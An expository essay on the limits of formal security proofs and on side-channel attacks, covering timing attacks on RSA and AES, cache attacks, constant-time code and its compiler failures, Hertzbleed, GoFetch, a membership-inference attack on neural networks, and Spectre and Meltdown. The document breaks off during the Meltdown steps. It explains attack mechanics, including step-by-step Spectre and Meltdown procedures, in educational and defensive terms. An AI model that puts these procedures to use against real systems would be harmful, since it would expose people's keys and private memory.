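# Side channels, new attack classes and the limits of security guarantees

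## What does a security guarantee promise, and what does it leave out?

Computer security is the study of how to keep a system working as its owners intend while somebody tries to make it do otherwise. Its usual goals are confidentiality (nobody reads what they should not), integrity (nobody changes what they should not) and availability (nobody stops legitimate users from using the system). For most software, the only evidence of security is that people have tested it, attacked it and repaired the flaws they found. A few systems, including some operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic software, have stronger evidence in the form of a mathematical proof that a certain kind of harm cannot happen.

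Attackers can break a system even when its security proof is correct. They can measure how long a computation takes, or disturb a memory chip until it holds a wrong value, and most proofs cover neither attack. The easiest way to see how this happens is to look at the parts of a guarantee.

### The form of a guarantee

Nearly every guarantee in the field has the same form: for every attacker in a set A, if the machine behaves like the model M and the assumptions H are true, then the property P holds. The security model is the written description of what the attacker can see and do, how the machine behaves, and what needs protection. A typical guarantee for an encryption scheme might be that an attacker who reads all the network traffic, but cannot carry out more than 2^100 steps of computation, learns nothing about a message except its length.

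A proof is valuable because it covers every attack within A and M, including those nobody has thought of, whereas testing covers only the attacks that the testers tried. The restriction to A and M is easy to overlook. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, quote a workshop report which claims that formal methods can prove a system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)", where the words in brackets substantially weaken the claim. "Secure" could mean that a system withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks available to someone with specified powers. Proofs provide the third kind of security, but Murray and van Oorschot suspect that non-experts think they provide the second.

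### Noninterference, and a program that leaks by the clock

The best-known property for P is noninterference, which *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined for a machine with several users. The paper separated the policy (what must not happen) from the model of the system (what the machine does), so that one could ask whether the model satisfies the policy. As SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, explains it, one domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs that the other sees afterwards.

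The exact definition is a thought experiment with deletions. Let w be any sequence of commands that the users give the machine, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G struck out. Write out(u, w) for what user u sees after the machine has processed w. Then G does not interfere with a second group G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

out(u, w) = out(u, purge(w)).

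If the members of G′ see the same thing whether or not G ever used the machine, they can learn nothing about what G did. For a single program, the same idea means that changing a secret input does not affect anything an unauthorised observer can see.

Now take a program of two lines.

```
if secret = 1 then count to 1,000,000
print "done"
```

Whether a program satisfies noninterference depends on what we assume an observer can see. For example, a program might print "done" whatever the secret is, but take longer for one value of the secret than for the other. If the observer sees only the printed text, the outputs are identical and the program satisfies noninterference. But an observer who times the program can learn the secret. If we redefine the output to include the time the text arrives, the outputs for secret = 0 and secret = 1 differ, and the same program violates noninterference.

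Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their output function contains all the information the system gives its users. They remarked in passing that users can presumably learn things in other ways, but did not describe them. One of these ways is through a side channel, a measurable effect of a computation, such as its running time, that reveals information the program never outputs.

The counting loop is visible in the source code, but *Reflections on security by design* (Askarov, 2025), a university lecture, includes a program whose delay is much harder to spot. The program reserves two blocks of memory that probably lie side by side, one for secret data and one for public data. If the secret number is above 42, it writes to the secret block. In either case, it then reads one value from the public block and counts how many clock cycles the read takes. The value was 0 both times, but the read took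 52 cycles when the secret was 100 and 7,335 when it was 0.

### The hardware underneath

That difference comes from parts of the machine that programmers rarely have to think about. A processor is much faster than main memory, so it keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If the data it needs is there (a cache hit), the read takes a few cycles or a few dozen. If not (a cache miss), the processor has to wait for main memory, commonly for a few hundred cycles. According to Askarov, writing to the secret block in his example also brings its public neighbour into the cache, so the later read is a hit.

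The operating system hands out memory in fixed-size blocks called pages, often of 4,096 bytes. For each program it keeps a table of the pages that the program may use, and the processor checks this table at each access. This check is the main barrier that stops one program from reading another's data. Programs cannot rewrite their own tables because they run at the processor's user privilege level, and only the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs at the level that can change the tables. Setting up a page on first use is slow, which may account for part of Askarov's gap of seven thousand cycles, since a cache miss alone usually produces a smaller gap.

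Programs also share processors. They take turns on one or run at the same time on the same chip, and in a cloud data centre they may belong to different customers. The page tables keep their data apart, but the programs still use the same cache. Askarov quotes a 1975 design rule from Saltzer and Schroeder that every mechanism users share is a potential path for information between them. The contents of caches and similar internal stores are called the processor's microarchitectural state. This state affects how fast a program runs but not its results, so the manual that defines the processor's instructions can mostly leave it out, and a model built from that manual leaves it out too.

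### Three ways out of the model

A successful attack on a verified system does not refute the proof, because the proof is about a model of the system. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of Rowhammer, an attack that changes bits in memory by rapidly accessing nearby cells. Such an attack succeeds because the guarantee does not fit the real world, and that fit can fail in three places.

**The attacker observes or does more than the model allows.** One group of researchers proved that ordinary programs on a widely used ARM processor design do not leak information to each other. Murray and van Oorschot point out that the model of each instruction covers its effect on registers, memory and a few other items, but includes no clock, so the theorem does not cover attackers who can measure time. Cryptographers had also proved the security of a variant of SSH, the standard protocol for logging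 in to remote machines. Others then broke it by sending ciphertext in small pieces and watching how the receiving computer reacted to malformed messages. Herley and van Oorschot explain in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, based on the attackers' own account, that the security model had left out the different ways in which real implementations report errors.

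**The real machine differs from the model.** Software proofs assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it, and Rowhammer violates that assumption. Provable claims about the cache can fail too. Suppose two lines of C code check whether an index lies inside an array and, if it does, read that element. One could model the cache and prove that this code touches only the parts of the cache that its own variables can occupy. The Spectre attack, made public in January 2018, showed that this conclusion can't be trusted on a real chip, because many processors start the read before the check has finished. The gap can also be much smaller. The hardware model for the verified kernel seL4 once omitted a minor piece of ARM processor state, which the kernel failed to clear when it switched between programs. This gave two isolated programs a possible way to signal to each other.

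Such gaps are not limited to exotic hardware effects. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) reports that a team examined two small processor designs with security proofs, listed nine assumptions behind the proofs, and found an attack through every one.

**A guarantee can cover a different property from the one people need.** Böhme gives the example of the protocol that computers in the Bitcoin network use to agree on a shared record. A published proof shows that it has safety and liveness, which roughly mean that honest participants do not end up with conflicting records and that the record keeps growing. But an attacker who can split the network can still make confirmed entries unreliable, so designers now also ask for a property called finality. Systems without proofs can have the same problem. In 2023, researchers found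 that a picture-cropping tool included in Google's Android system since 2018 left the cropped-out part in the file. People had shared images believing that they had removed a card number. Apparently, nobody had written down deletion of the cropped-out data as a security requirement.

These three overlap. One can describe the two-line program as facing an attacker with an extra power, or as satisfying a property that leaves out time. Murray and van Oorschot use Spectre to show a wrong model of the processor, while Böhme uses it to show a missing property. The choice of description matters mostly for the repair, because it determines whether the defender widens the set of attackers, corrects the machine model or states a new requirement.

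### A new bug, a new instance, a new class

Some successful attacks surprise defenders more than others. Böhme mentions a buffer overflow in the most widely used implementation of SHA-3, a standard function for computing digital fingerprints of data. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, and this one let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. It was a serious new bug, but programmers had known about bugs of this kind for decades, and the remedy was to correct the code.

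A known channel can also appear in a new place. Many programming languages have a garbage collector, a component that reclaims memory the program no longer needs. Pedersen and Askarov showed in 2017 that it can leak secrets through timing. If a secret bit is 1, the program creates and discards a very large array. The next large request for memory then takes a different time, because the collector may have to clean up first. By repeating the measurement, they extracted about one byte per second from a Java program, and the attack also worked in the JavaScript engine V8. Timing was already a known channel. Askarov traces the general idea of such channels to Lampson in 1973 and timing attacks on encryption to Kocher in 1996. A defender whose model already included time would still have had to extend it to the garbage collector.

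A new attack class is a new mechanism that invalidates an assumption many defences relied on. Herley and van Oorschot give the example of return-oriented programming. Defenders had commonly assumed that an attacker who cannot insert malicious code into a program cannot make it behave maliciously. Return-oriented programming makes a program behave maliciously using its own legitimate code, by running fragments of that code in an order the programmer never intended. Patching a single program does not restore the assumption. Herley and van Oorschot distinguish papers that present attacks of this kind, which force people to rethink architectures and defences, from papers that exploit one implementation error.

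A workable test for a new class of attack is to ask what has to change afterwards: one program, the reach of an existing defence, or the security model itself. The test will not settle every case. Herley and van Oorschot cite critics who saw the side-channel attacks against SSH and TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, as only "a clever variant" of the type of attack that the proof was supposed to exclude. Any claim about how often new classes appear also depends on how they are counted, since someone who treats every leak through a cache as one class will find far fewer than someone who counts mechanisms. Spectre is a new class if we count by mechanism, because the cache was an old channel but using instructions that the processor later discards to put secrets into it was new.

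### What a proof is worth

Herley and van Oorschot argue that nobody can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable. They start from a distinction that other sciences take as settled. Deductive statements follow with certainty from axioms and concern only the things the axioms define, while inductive statements concern the world and may be overturned by the next observation. A security proof is deductive, but whether a given server meets the proof's assumptions is an inductive matter, so any conclusion the proof supports about that server is uncertain. A proof is still valuable because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". When reports suggested that the US National Security Agency could defeat a common method of agreeing on encryption keys, outside researchers could work out where the weakness probably lay because the method rested on so few assumptions.

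This works only if people can find the assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot sort them into conditions that the person installing the system can control, such as keeping certain features switched off; expectations about the attacker; and hypotheses about the surroundings, such as that the hardware meets its specification. It can be tempting to assume a weaker attacker, since that can always make a proof go through. Murray and van Oorschot compare the whole list to the fine print in an insurance policy, and it can be very hard to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to teach it.

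Researchers can also change a protocol in order to analyse it. Two cryptographers did this with WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, by adding a message to it. Their theorem therefore applies to a version that nobody had deployed, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the extra message stops a real attack or only helps with the proof.

Murray and van Oorschot expect a proof to keep some of its value when one of its many assumptions turns out to be false, but they know of no way to measure how much. Much must depend on which assumption it is. The stopwatch reveals the two-line program's secret, but the proof still shows that the program doesn't print it. A flipped bit in memory could change the program itself, and then the proof would guarantee very little.

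Böhme reaches the most pessimistic conclusion of the three works. He lists nine obstacles to reliable statements about security and argues that we must assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. The first obstacle is "unknown unknowns", properties that nobody knows to ask for until an attacker profits from their absence. Even a property that everyone wants must be defined precisely enough to check, and an attacker may defeat its purpose without violating the definition. This supports the claim that no method can exclude every flaw. But Böhme picked his examples because the defences failed, so they cannot show how often defences hold. His assumption is best read as a precaution, since he does not show that every large system contains an exploitable flaw.

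Böhme proposes verifying a system under explicit assumptions, properties and rules of reasoning, then attacking the real system. If an attack succeeds, the next step is to find out which assumption, property or rule allowed it and correct that until the formal account counts the attack as a violation. The system is then repaired, verified again and attacked again. Herley and van Oorschot, as Böhme reads them, think nobody can bridge the gap between proofs and the world, but he thinks each counterexample narrows it. The procedure is sensible, but it stops when nobody can find another counterexample, which depends on who is looking and how hard. Böhme concedes that a system may merely appear secure until someone has a reason to attack it.

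The skill a defender needs depends on whether attackers can keep finding new classes of attack that defeat existing defences. If the supply of new classes runs low, or if some defences hold even against undiscovered classes, then security has a capability threshold, meaning that a defender who reaches a fixed level of skill stays safe however strong attackers become. If more capable attackers, including those with better AI, can always find another class outside the current security model, the defender needs capability parity, or roughly the same ability to discover attacks as the attacker.

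## How does running time reveal a secret that the mathematics hides?

Public-key cryptography depends on calculations that are easy to do and hard to undo. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange and in RSA, two widely used schemes, the owner of a secret number x computes

R = y^x mod n,

which means multiplying x copies of y together and keeping the remainder after division by n. An eavesdropper can often see y and n, and sometimes R as well. For numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to work back to x on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. But the calculation takes time, and an eavesdropper can measure that too. In 1996 Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, showed that such measurements can be enough to find the whole of x.

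### Recovering an exponent one bit at a time

No computer multiplies x copies of y one after another, because x is far too large. A common shortcut, square-and-multiply, goes through the binary digits of x from the left:

```
s = 1
for each bit of x:
    if the bit is 1:   r = s * y mod n
    otherwise:         r = s
    s = r * r mod n
the answer is the last r
```

If x is 11, or 1011 in binary, r takes the values y, y², y⁵ and y¹¹. The computer multiplies by y only when the bit is 1, so a key with more 1s takes longer. The total time reveals roughly how many 1s the key has, which is a small leak. Timing can reveal more than that, though many people would have guessed otherwise.

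Kocher found the 1s by using the fact that multiplying modulo n takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. Suppose the attacker has timed many operations on known values of y and already knows the first few bits of x. For each y, he can run the loop up to that point, so he knows s and can work out how long the next multiplication, s * y mod n, would take. If the next bit is 1, the victim performed that multiplication, and the values of y that make it slow will tend to have longer total times. If the bit is 0, the victim skipped it and there is no such tendency. The attacker then repeats this for the next bit, using the same timings.

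In practice the attacker compares variances. If one pass through the loop takes time t, there are w passes and the measurement error is e, the total times have variance Var(e) + w·Var(t). If the attacker has guessed b bits correctly and subtracts the predicted time of those b passes from each measurement, the variance drops to Var(e) + (w − b)·Var(t). If the last guess is wrong, the last predicted time is unrelated to what the victim's machine did, so subtracting it adds variation and the variance is Var(e) + (w − b + 2)·Var(t). The attacker keeps the guess with the smaller variance. After a wrong bit, none of the later predictions match the timings, so the attacker can go back and correct the mistake.

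Kocher tried this on a 120 MHz Pentium with a 512-bit modulus and a 256-bit exponent. One multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12, and a whole exponentiation took about 420,000, with a standard deviation of 235. The attacker was therefore looking for an effect of about 12 microseconds in totals that varied by 235. Kocher's formula predicted that 250 timings would point to the correct guess over a wrong one 84% of the time, and in his trials they did so 88.5% of the time.

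### Why noise only raises the cost

An obvious defence is to add random delays. Suppose that two possible values of a key bit change the average running time by d, and that single measurements scatter around their average with standard deviation σ. The average of N measurements scatters by only σ/√N, so the attacker can tell the two values apart once N reaches roughly

N ≈ (σ/d)².

A difference of 1 microsecond under 100 microseconds of noise takes about 10,000 measurements. With ten times the noise, it takes about a million.

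Kocher gives the example of a system whose timings have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and which an attacker can break with 1,000 measurements. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises the number to (1000/10)² × 1000, or ten million. Most attackers cannot collect that many, but cryptographers usually want a far larger margin, and the delays would slow every operation by several seconds. By comparison, ten extra bits of key make exhaustive search about a thousand times harder with almost no effect on the user, while a thousandfold increase in the number of timings requires about 32 times as much noise.

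Kocher's preferred repair was blinding. Before the exponentiation, the software multiplies the input by a secret random number, and afterwards it removes the effect from the answer. The attacker no longer knows which number the machine is working on, so he can't predict how long any step should take. Kocher noted that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks, since the timing of a badly designed routine could still reveal information. He also warned that performing the multiplication every time and discarding unneeded results would not be enough, because the later squarings would still take different times.

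### Timing a server from another building

For some years people regarded timing attacks as a problem for smart cards and other small devices. They expected the many processes running at once on a busy web server to hide the timing differences. Common RSA software also seemed safe because it splits the calculation between p and q, the two secret prime factors of n, and Kocher's original attack does not work on that version.

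Brumley and Boneh showed in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003) that both beliefs were wrong. They attacked OpenSSL 0.9.7, a library that many web servers used for encryption. When the server receives a number g to decrypt, it reduces g modulo q. The result is large if g is just below q but very small if g is just above it. Two speed optimisations in OpenSSL treat large and small numbers differently, so the decryption time changes abruptly at q.

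That allows a binary search for q. An attacker who knows the leading bits of q sends one number with those bits followed by zeros, and a second that is identical except that the next bit is 1. If the next bit of q is 1, both numbers lie below q and take similar times. If it is 0, q lies between them and the times differ. The server rejects both messages as badly formed, but the attacker needs only to measure the delay before the rejection. Once he has half the bits of q, a known algorithm finds the rest.

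Brumley and Boneh measured 400 neighbouring values for each number, seven times each, for a total of about 1.4 million queries for a 1,024-bit key. The attack took about two hours. It also worked on a web server half a mile away, with three routers in between. OpenSSL already offered blinding as an option, but common applications left it off. Blinding became the default in version 0.9.7b, and the attack then failed. According to published estimates, blinding reduces speed by 2% to 10%.

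In another experiment, they added six do-nothing instructions to the attacking test program. This shifted the library code's position in memory, which reversed the direction of the timing difference for one key bit. A developer who tests one build and finds no leak has therefore learned little about the next build.

### Cache attacks

Blinding depends on the algebra of RSA and Diffie–Hellman. Fast software for AES, the standard cipher for encrypting bulk data, leaks differently because it replaces much of the arithmetic with table lookups. In the first round, each lookup position is the XOR of a message byte and a key byte. Any two of these three values determine the third, so an attacker who knows the message byte and learns the position can compute the key byte.

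In *AES timing variability at a glance*, Bernstein published timings from several processor families and rejected the claim that these look-ups can easily be made to take constant time. He attributed that claim to the designers of AES and the officials who selected it. The timings varied because of cache hits and misses, and in *Cache-timing attacks on AES* (Bernstein, 2004) he warned that software can hardly avoid this variation on modern processors. In 2005 he announced that he had recovered a complete key from a server on another computer, a Pentium III running OpenSSL's AES. He first recorded how encryption time varied with each message byte on a machine whose key he knew, then looked for the same pattern, shifted by the unknown key, in the target's timings. This gave him 105 of the 128 key bits, and he tried the 2^23 remaining possibilities one by one (Bernstein, 2005, *AES cache timing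 attack*).

The server was somewhat artificial because it measured its own encryption time and reported it to the attacker, as Hal Finney noted in a mailing-list discussion of the attack. Finney thought an ordinary server would also be vulnerable, given enough requests to average out the noise. Others found the attack impractical, and St Denis (2005) objected to the amount of data it needed. Bonneau and Mironov (2006) soon greatly weakened that objection in *Cache-Collision Timing Attacks Against AES*, where they recovered a full key under the best conditions from 2^13 (about 8,000) timings, an improvement of almost four orders of magnitude.

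An attacker who can run a program on the victim's processor can learn still more, because he can examine the cache directly. One technique from *Cache attacks and Countermeasures* (Osvik, Shamir and Tromer, 2005) became known as Prime+Probe. The attacker fills part of the cache with his own data, lets the victim encrypt something, and then times how long it takes to read his data back. A slow read means that the victim's table look-ups pushed the attacker's data out, which reveals roughly which part of the table the victim used. Memory protection does not prevent this, because the attacker reads only his own memory. Osvik and colleagues recovered the full AES key of an encrypted Linux disk partition after 800 writes, which took 65 milliseconds.

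Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner's Flush+Reload attack of 2014 exploited the same leak as the one in Kocher's loop, but it let the attacker observe each step instead of inferring it from the total time. Operating systems often keep a single copy of a software library in memory and let several programs use it. The attacker removes one small piece of that shared copy from the cache, waits, and reads it back. A fast read means that the victim used that piece while the attacker waited. Yarom and Falkner followed the exponentiation loop in GnuPG, a popular encryption program, by monitoring the pieces of code that square and multiply. They recovered on average about 97% of the bits of an RSA key from a single signature or decryption, and the attacker did not need to be on the same processor core as the victim.

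### Constant-time code and how to check it

The usual fix is constant-time code. The name is a little misleading, since such code may still take longer for longer messages or on a busy machine. *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* (2025) gives the core requirement that neither the program's path nor the memory locations it accesses may depend on secret data. A stricter version also forbids using secrets in instructions whose duration depends on the numbers they process, such as division on many processors.

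The definition contains a leakage model, an assumption about what the attacker can see. Let trace(p, k) be the list of instructions executed, memory addresses accessed and inputs to variable-time instructions when the program runs on public data p and secret k. The code is constant-time if

trace(p, k) = trace(p, k′)

for every p and every pair of secrets k and k′. This is noninterference again, with the trace in place of the printed output. If the attacker can observe only things that the trace determines, he learns nothing about the secret.

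Suppose a program must choose x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. An "if" statement would put the bit into the trace. Constant-time code uses arithmetic instead:

```
mask   = 0 - bit        (all ones if bit is 1, all zeros if bit is 0)
result = (x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)
```

The processor executes the same instructions in both cases. Programmers also avoid table look-ups at secret positions and loops that stop early.

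Developers check such code in several ways. The tool ctgrind marks secret data and reports when a branch or an address depends on it, while dudect times the code on two sets of inputs and tests whether the distributions of running times differ. Other tools compare traces, as *DALC-CT* (2026) does for low-level code. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) ran programs in an emulator with different keys but the same random numbers, so any difference between two traces had to come from the key. All these tests can miss a leak that appears only for keys nobody tried. A formal proof would rule out such a leak, but only in the version of the program that the proof describes.

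Even perfect constant-time cryptography protects only the cryptographic operations. *Why Constant-Time Crypto?*, an essay by the developer of the BearSSL encryption library, points out that if an attacker can measure time, anything else the system does with secret data may leak too. The 2025 work on protocols looks for such leaks, such as error handling that depends on a secret even though the encryption itself is flawless.

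### When the compiler undoes the repair

Programmers mostly write constant-time code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions. The compiler must preserve the program's results, but it doesn't have to preserve the trace. Brumley and Boneh had already warned that a compiler might remove dummy steps added for protection.

Schneider and colleagues tested how often this happens. They compiled the March 2023 versions of eight well-known cryptographic libraries for six kinds of processor, using many versions of the two main open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM. Of 5,716 compiled programs, 7.5% contained at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% contained at least one memory access that did. In several cases, LLVM detected that the mask calculation above chooses between two values and replaced it with a branch, or with a memory access whose address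 depended on the secret bit.

One of the affected libraries was HACL*, whose source code had been formally proved free of such leaks. The proof applied only to the source code, and the assumption that compilation would preserve the property failed. Problems were more common on less popular processors, and turning off optimisation reduced them but did not eliminate them. These percentages describe a wide range of test builds, including unusual ones, so they do not estimate how many installed programs leak. Schneider and colleagues also did not show that attackers could exploit every case. When they published, two of the development teams had supplied fixes and others were working on them.

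When developers fix these leaks one at a time, the next compiler release can introduce more. *FreeSBee* (2026) instead has the compiler remove them. It adds a step to CompCert, a C compiler proven to produce code that computes what the source code specifies. The new step tracks which data are secret and rewrites code that would leak them. The published test so far is on an application that uses AES. Because *FreeSBee* works without knowledge of the target hardware, it is easy to deploy but cannot rule out leaks that arise in a particular chip.

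KyberSlash, which researchers disclosed in late 2023, shows that a single type of instruction can expose a secret key. Kyber is a method for agreeing on encryption keys that is designed to resist quantum computers, and the US institute NIST has since standardised a version of it. Its official reference code divided a secret-dependent number by a constant. Compilers often turn such a division into a multiplication, but with some settings they produce a real division instruction. On many processors, that instruction takes longer for some numbers than for others. Researchers recovered secret keys on two small ARM processors in minutes or hours, depending on which division they exploited. The code violated the strict definition of constant time but satisfied the looser one, which considers only branches and memory addresses. Schneider and colleagues, for example, excluded variable-time instructions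 from their study. Developers replaced the divisions with multiplications and shifts, and the researchers extended a checking tool to flag divisions of secret data.

### When the hardware leaks more than the trace

In 1996, Kocher listed cache hits, compiler optimisations and variable-time multiplication and division as sources of timing leaks. The later attacks on AES, the compiler failures and KyberSlash all involved these known dangers. Programmers are harder to blame for Hertzbleed and GoFetch, which work even on code that meets the strict definition of constant-time.

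Hertzbleed (2022) exploits how processors manage power. A modern processor lowers its clock frequency when it would otherwise exceed its power or heat limits. An instruction's power use depends partly on the data, since changing more bits takes more energy. Two runs with identical traces can therefore proceed at different frequencies and finish at different times. The attack sent specially chosen messages to servers running SIKE, then a candidate for quantum-resistant key exchange. If a guess about a key bit was right, many intermediate values became zero and the server used less power. The attack recovered full keys by timing the responses from another machine.

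Hertzbleed broke the assumption that a fixed list of instructions takes the same time whatever the data. Engineers had known for decades that power use reveals secrets, but measuring it normally required equipment near the device. Hertzbleed turned this leak into a timing attack. Intel and AMD advised developers on protecting their code rather than changing how their processors behave. The maintainers of two SIKE libraries blocked the messages the attack needed. Locking the processor's frequency also suppresses the leak, but it reduces performance.

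**GoFetch (2024)** exploits a prefetcher, a circuit that loads data into the cache before a program needs it. Most prefetchers predict which addresses to load from the addresses a program has already used. The one in Apple's M-series processors also checks the data for values that look like memory addresses, and loads whatever is stored there. Constant-time code never uses a secret as an address, but this prefetcher can. The attacker chooses inputs so that an intermediate result looks like an address only if a guess about the key is correct, then uses a cache attack to detect whether the prefetcher tried to load from it. GoFetch extracted keys from implementations of RSA, Diffie–Hellman, Kyber and the signature scheme Dilithium.

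The leakage model here assumed that only the program's own instructions determine which addresses reach the cache. Nobody could remove the prefetcher from chips already sold. On the M3, software can switch it off during sensitive work. On the earlier chips, developers have to use measures such as blinding or moving the cryptography to the slower cores, where the prefetcher does not operate.

**GATEBLEED** (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) concerns artificial intelligence rather than cryptography. It examines AMX, the matrix-multiplication unit in recent Intel server processors. The chip saves power by shutting AMX down in stages when it is idle, so a multiplication takes about 50 cycles if the unit has just been used and about 20,000 after a long pause. A program on the same core can therefore time its own multiplication to learn whether another program has recently used AMX.

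Some neural networks stop early when they are confident, and they tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. By detecting early stops, Kalyanapu and colleagues could tell whether an input had been in the training data with 81% accuracy for one language-type model and over 99% for an image classifier. They needed neither the model's answers nor its confidence scores. Hiding those scores, a common defence against this kind of attack, assumes that the attacker can see only what the model returns.

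Unlike Hertzbleed, GateBleed does not defeat constant-time code. The numbers being multiplied did not affect the five power stages. The networks leaked because private values determined whether they used AMX, which the constant-time rules forbid. But almost nobody writes neural networks to those rules, since the purpose of stopping early is to skip unnecessary work. Locking the frequency doesn't help, because frequency changes don't cause this delay. Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants in June 2024. The researchers' preferred remedy, powering AMX off whenever the processor switches between programs, would increase power consumption by 2% to 12%.

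### Old timing leaks in deployed phones

An attacker does not need these newer effects if the installed code still has an old leak. *DROIDCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey, tested the key storage system of about 600 million Android devices between March and May 2024. Phone and chip makers supply their own code for this system, usually without publishing it.

The researchers looked for a known leak in ECDSA, a common signature scheme. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and carelessly written code finishes sooner when that number is short. An attacker who collects enough signatures made with short numbers can calculate the signing key. Of 131,755 device samples with at least 10,000 signatures each, 3,159 (2.4%) matched the pattern expected from a leak. On one phone they examined closely, signing was about 2 milliseconds faster when the number was at least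 8 bits shorter than full length.

The 2.4% is a rough figure. The initial filter accepted any correlation above 0.005 between signing time and the length of the secret number, but with only 10,000 signatures, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.01 in either direction, so some of the flagged devices may be false alarms. The test must also have missed some vulnerable devices, because it measured time only in milliseconds and could not detect leaks through the cache. Moghimi and colleagues describe their results as an initial screen for laboratory work.

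Some of the flagged devices ran what was then the latest version of Android, so the leak is not confined to old phones. Older phones are harder to fix, because by the time of publication Google had ended security support for every Android version before 13, and manufacturers often do not supply their own patches for older models.

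## How do Spectre and Meltdown read data the program was never allowed to read?

The timing attacks in the previous section recovered secrets that a program was using during the attack, such as a server's decryption key. Spectre and Meltdown, two related attacks made public together, can also use cache timing to read data that the program under attack has no reason to access, such as a password stored elsewhere in memory.

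### Instructions that run and then disappear

When an instruction has to wait for main memory, a modern processor starts later instructions whose inputs are ready, which is called out-of-order execution. The processor makes their results permanent only in the program's order, so the program computes the same thing in less time.

A processor often reaches an "if" that depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory. A circuit called the branch predictor then picks the likelier path based on what happened before. The processor saves a copy of its registers, the small stores for the values it is working on, and continues along that path, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor restores the registers and takes the other path, having lost little time compared with waiting.

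Researchers call an instruction transient if the processor runs it and later discards it. Transient instructions leave no mark on the registers or the contents of memory, but they do change the cache. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues explain in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) that designers had assumed these cache changes did not matter for security.

### Spectre variant 1: getting past a bounds check

The standard example is the kind of code mentioned earlier, which checks an index before using it:

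```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

Here array1 is a list of bytes, and x comes from someone the program does not trust. Suppose the list has 16 entries and the attacker wants a byte k stored elsewhere in the victim's memory. The attacker can calculate the value of x that makes array1[x] refer to k. The check is meant to reject that value.

1. The attacker runs the code several times with valid values of x, so that the predictor expects the check to succeed.
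2. He gets array1_size out of the cache. The next check will have to wait for main memory.
3. He supplies the forbidden x. The processor predicts that the check will succeed and reads k.
4. Still ahead of the check, the processor multiplies k by 256 and reads that position in array2. This brings one small piece of array2 into the cache, and which piece it is depends on k.
5. The value of array1_size arrives and the check fails. The processor discards k and y, but the piece of array2 stays in the cache.
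6. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 possible positions in array2. One is fast, and its position gives k.

The multiplication only spaces the positions out so that no two share a cache line, which is the block of 64 or 128 bytes that a cache loads at once. An attacker who cannot read array2 can use Prime+Probe instead, or call the same code with valid values of x and see which call runs quickly.

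Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes per second this way with unoptimised code on an Intel-based tablet. The processor ran far enough ahead that the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions inserted between the check and the reads. They found the same weakness in AMD processors and in ARM-based phone chips.

The victim program in this example has no bug. It tests x before using it, and y never officially receives the forbidden value. The processor also behaves as its manual specifies, since the manual describes registers and memory and both end up correct. A memory-safe language does not help either, because such languages prevent out-of-bounds reads largely by inserting checks like this one, and the attack runs past the check. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated this in JavaScript, the memory-safe language of web pages, with a script that read the private memory of the Chrome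 process it ran in. Chrome already gave scripts a deliberately imprecise clock to hinder timing attacks, so the script started a second thread to count continuously and used the count as a clock.

Constant-time code has the same problem, because transient reads do not appear in the trace that its definition compares.

### Spectre variant 2: sending the victim somewhere else

Variant 1 needs a vulnerable check in the victim's code. Variant 2 exploits indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program looks up as it runs, for example when it calls one of several functions. The processor predicts the destination using the branch target buffer, a table of earlier jumps.

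On the chips that Kocher and colleagues examined, programs sharing a processor core also shared the branch predictor's table of jump destinations, and the predictor did not distinguish between entries from different processes. An attacker could therefore make jumps in his own program until the table contained the destination he wanted. When the victim program reached a similar jump, the processor transiently ran the victim's code from that destination. The attacker would choose the location of a gadget, a short piece of the victim's existing code that reads from a chosen address and leaves a trace in the cache. In a test on Windows, a standard system library contained a suitable gadget of only two instructions.

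This resembles return-oriented programming, except that the attacker needs no bug in the victim. Spectre is also weaker in that it breaks confidentiality but not integrity, because discarded instructions cannot change the victim's data.

### Meltdown: reading the kernel directly

In both Spectre variants, the victim's own code reads memory that the victim is allowed to read. In Meltdown, the attacker's own program reads the kernel's memory.

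This was possible because operating systems mapped the kernel's memory in every program's page table, and only a permission mark on each page prevented access at the user privilege level. This made entering the kernel quick, since the processor did not have to change tables. The kernel also needs to work on other programs' data, so its part of the table covered all of the machine's physical memory on Linux and OS X, and a large part of it on Windows.

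A program that reads a kernel address triggers an exception, which normally terminates it. But the affected Intel chips fetched the data while they were still checking the permission, and raised the exception only when the read instruction was due to become official. Until then, later instructions could use the data. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, turned this race into an attack with three steps:

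1. Read a byte from a kernel address into a register.
2. Before the exception takes effect, multiply the byte by 4,096 and read that position in an array belonging to the attacker.
3. Survive the exception, then use Flush+Reload to find out which page of the array is in the cache.

The rules of the instruction set held here too. The processor refused the read, raised the exception and never officially delivered the byte.

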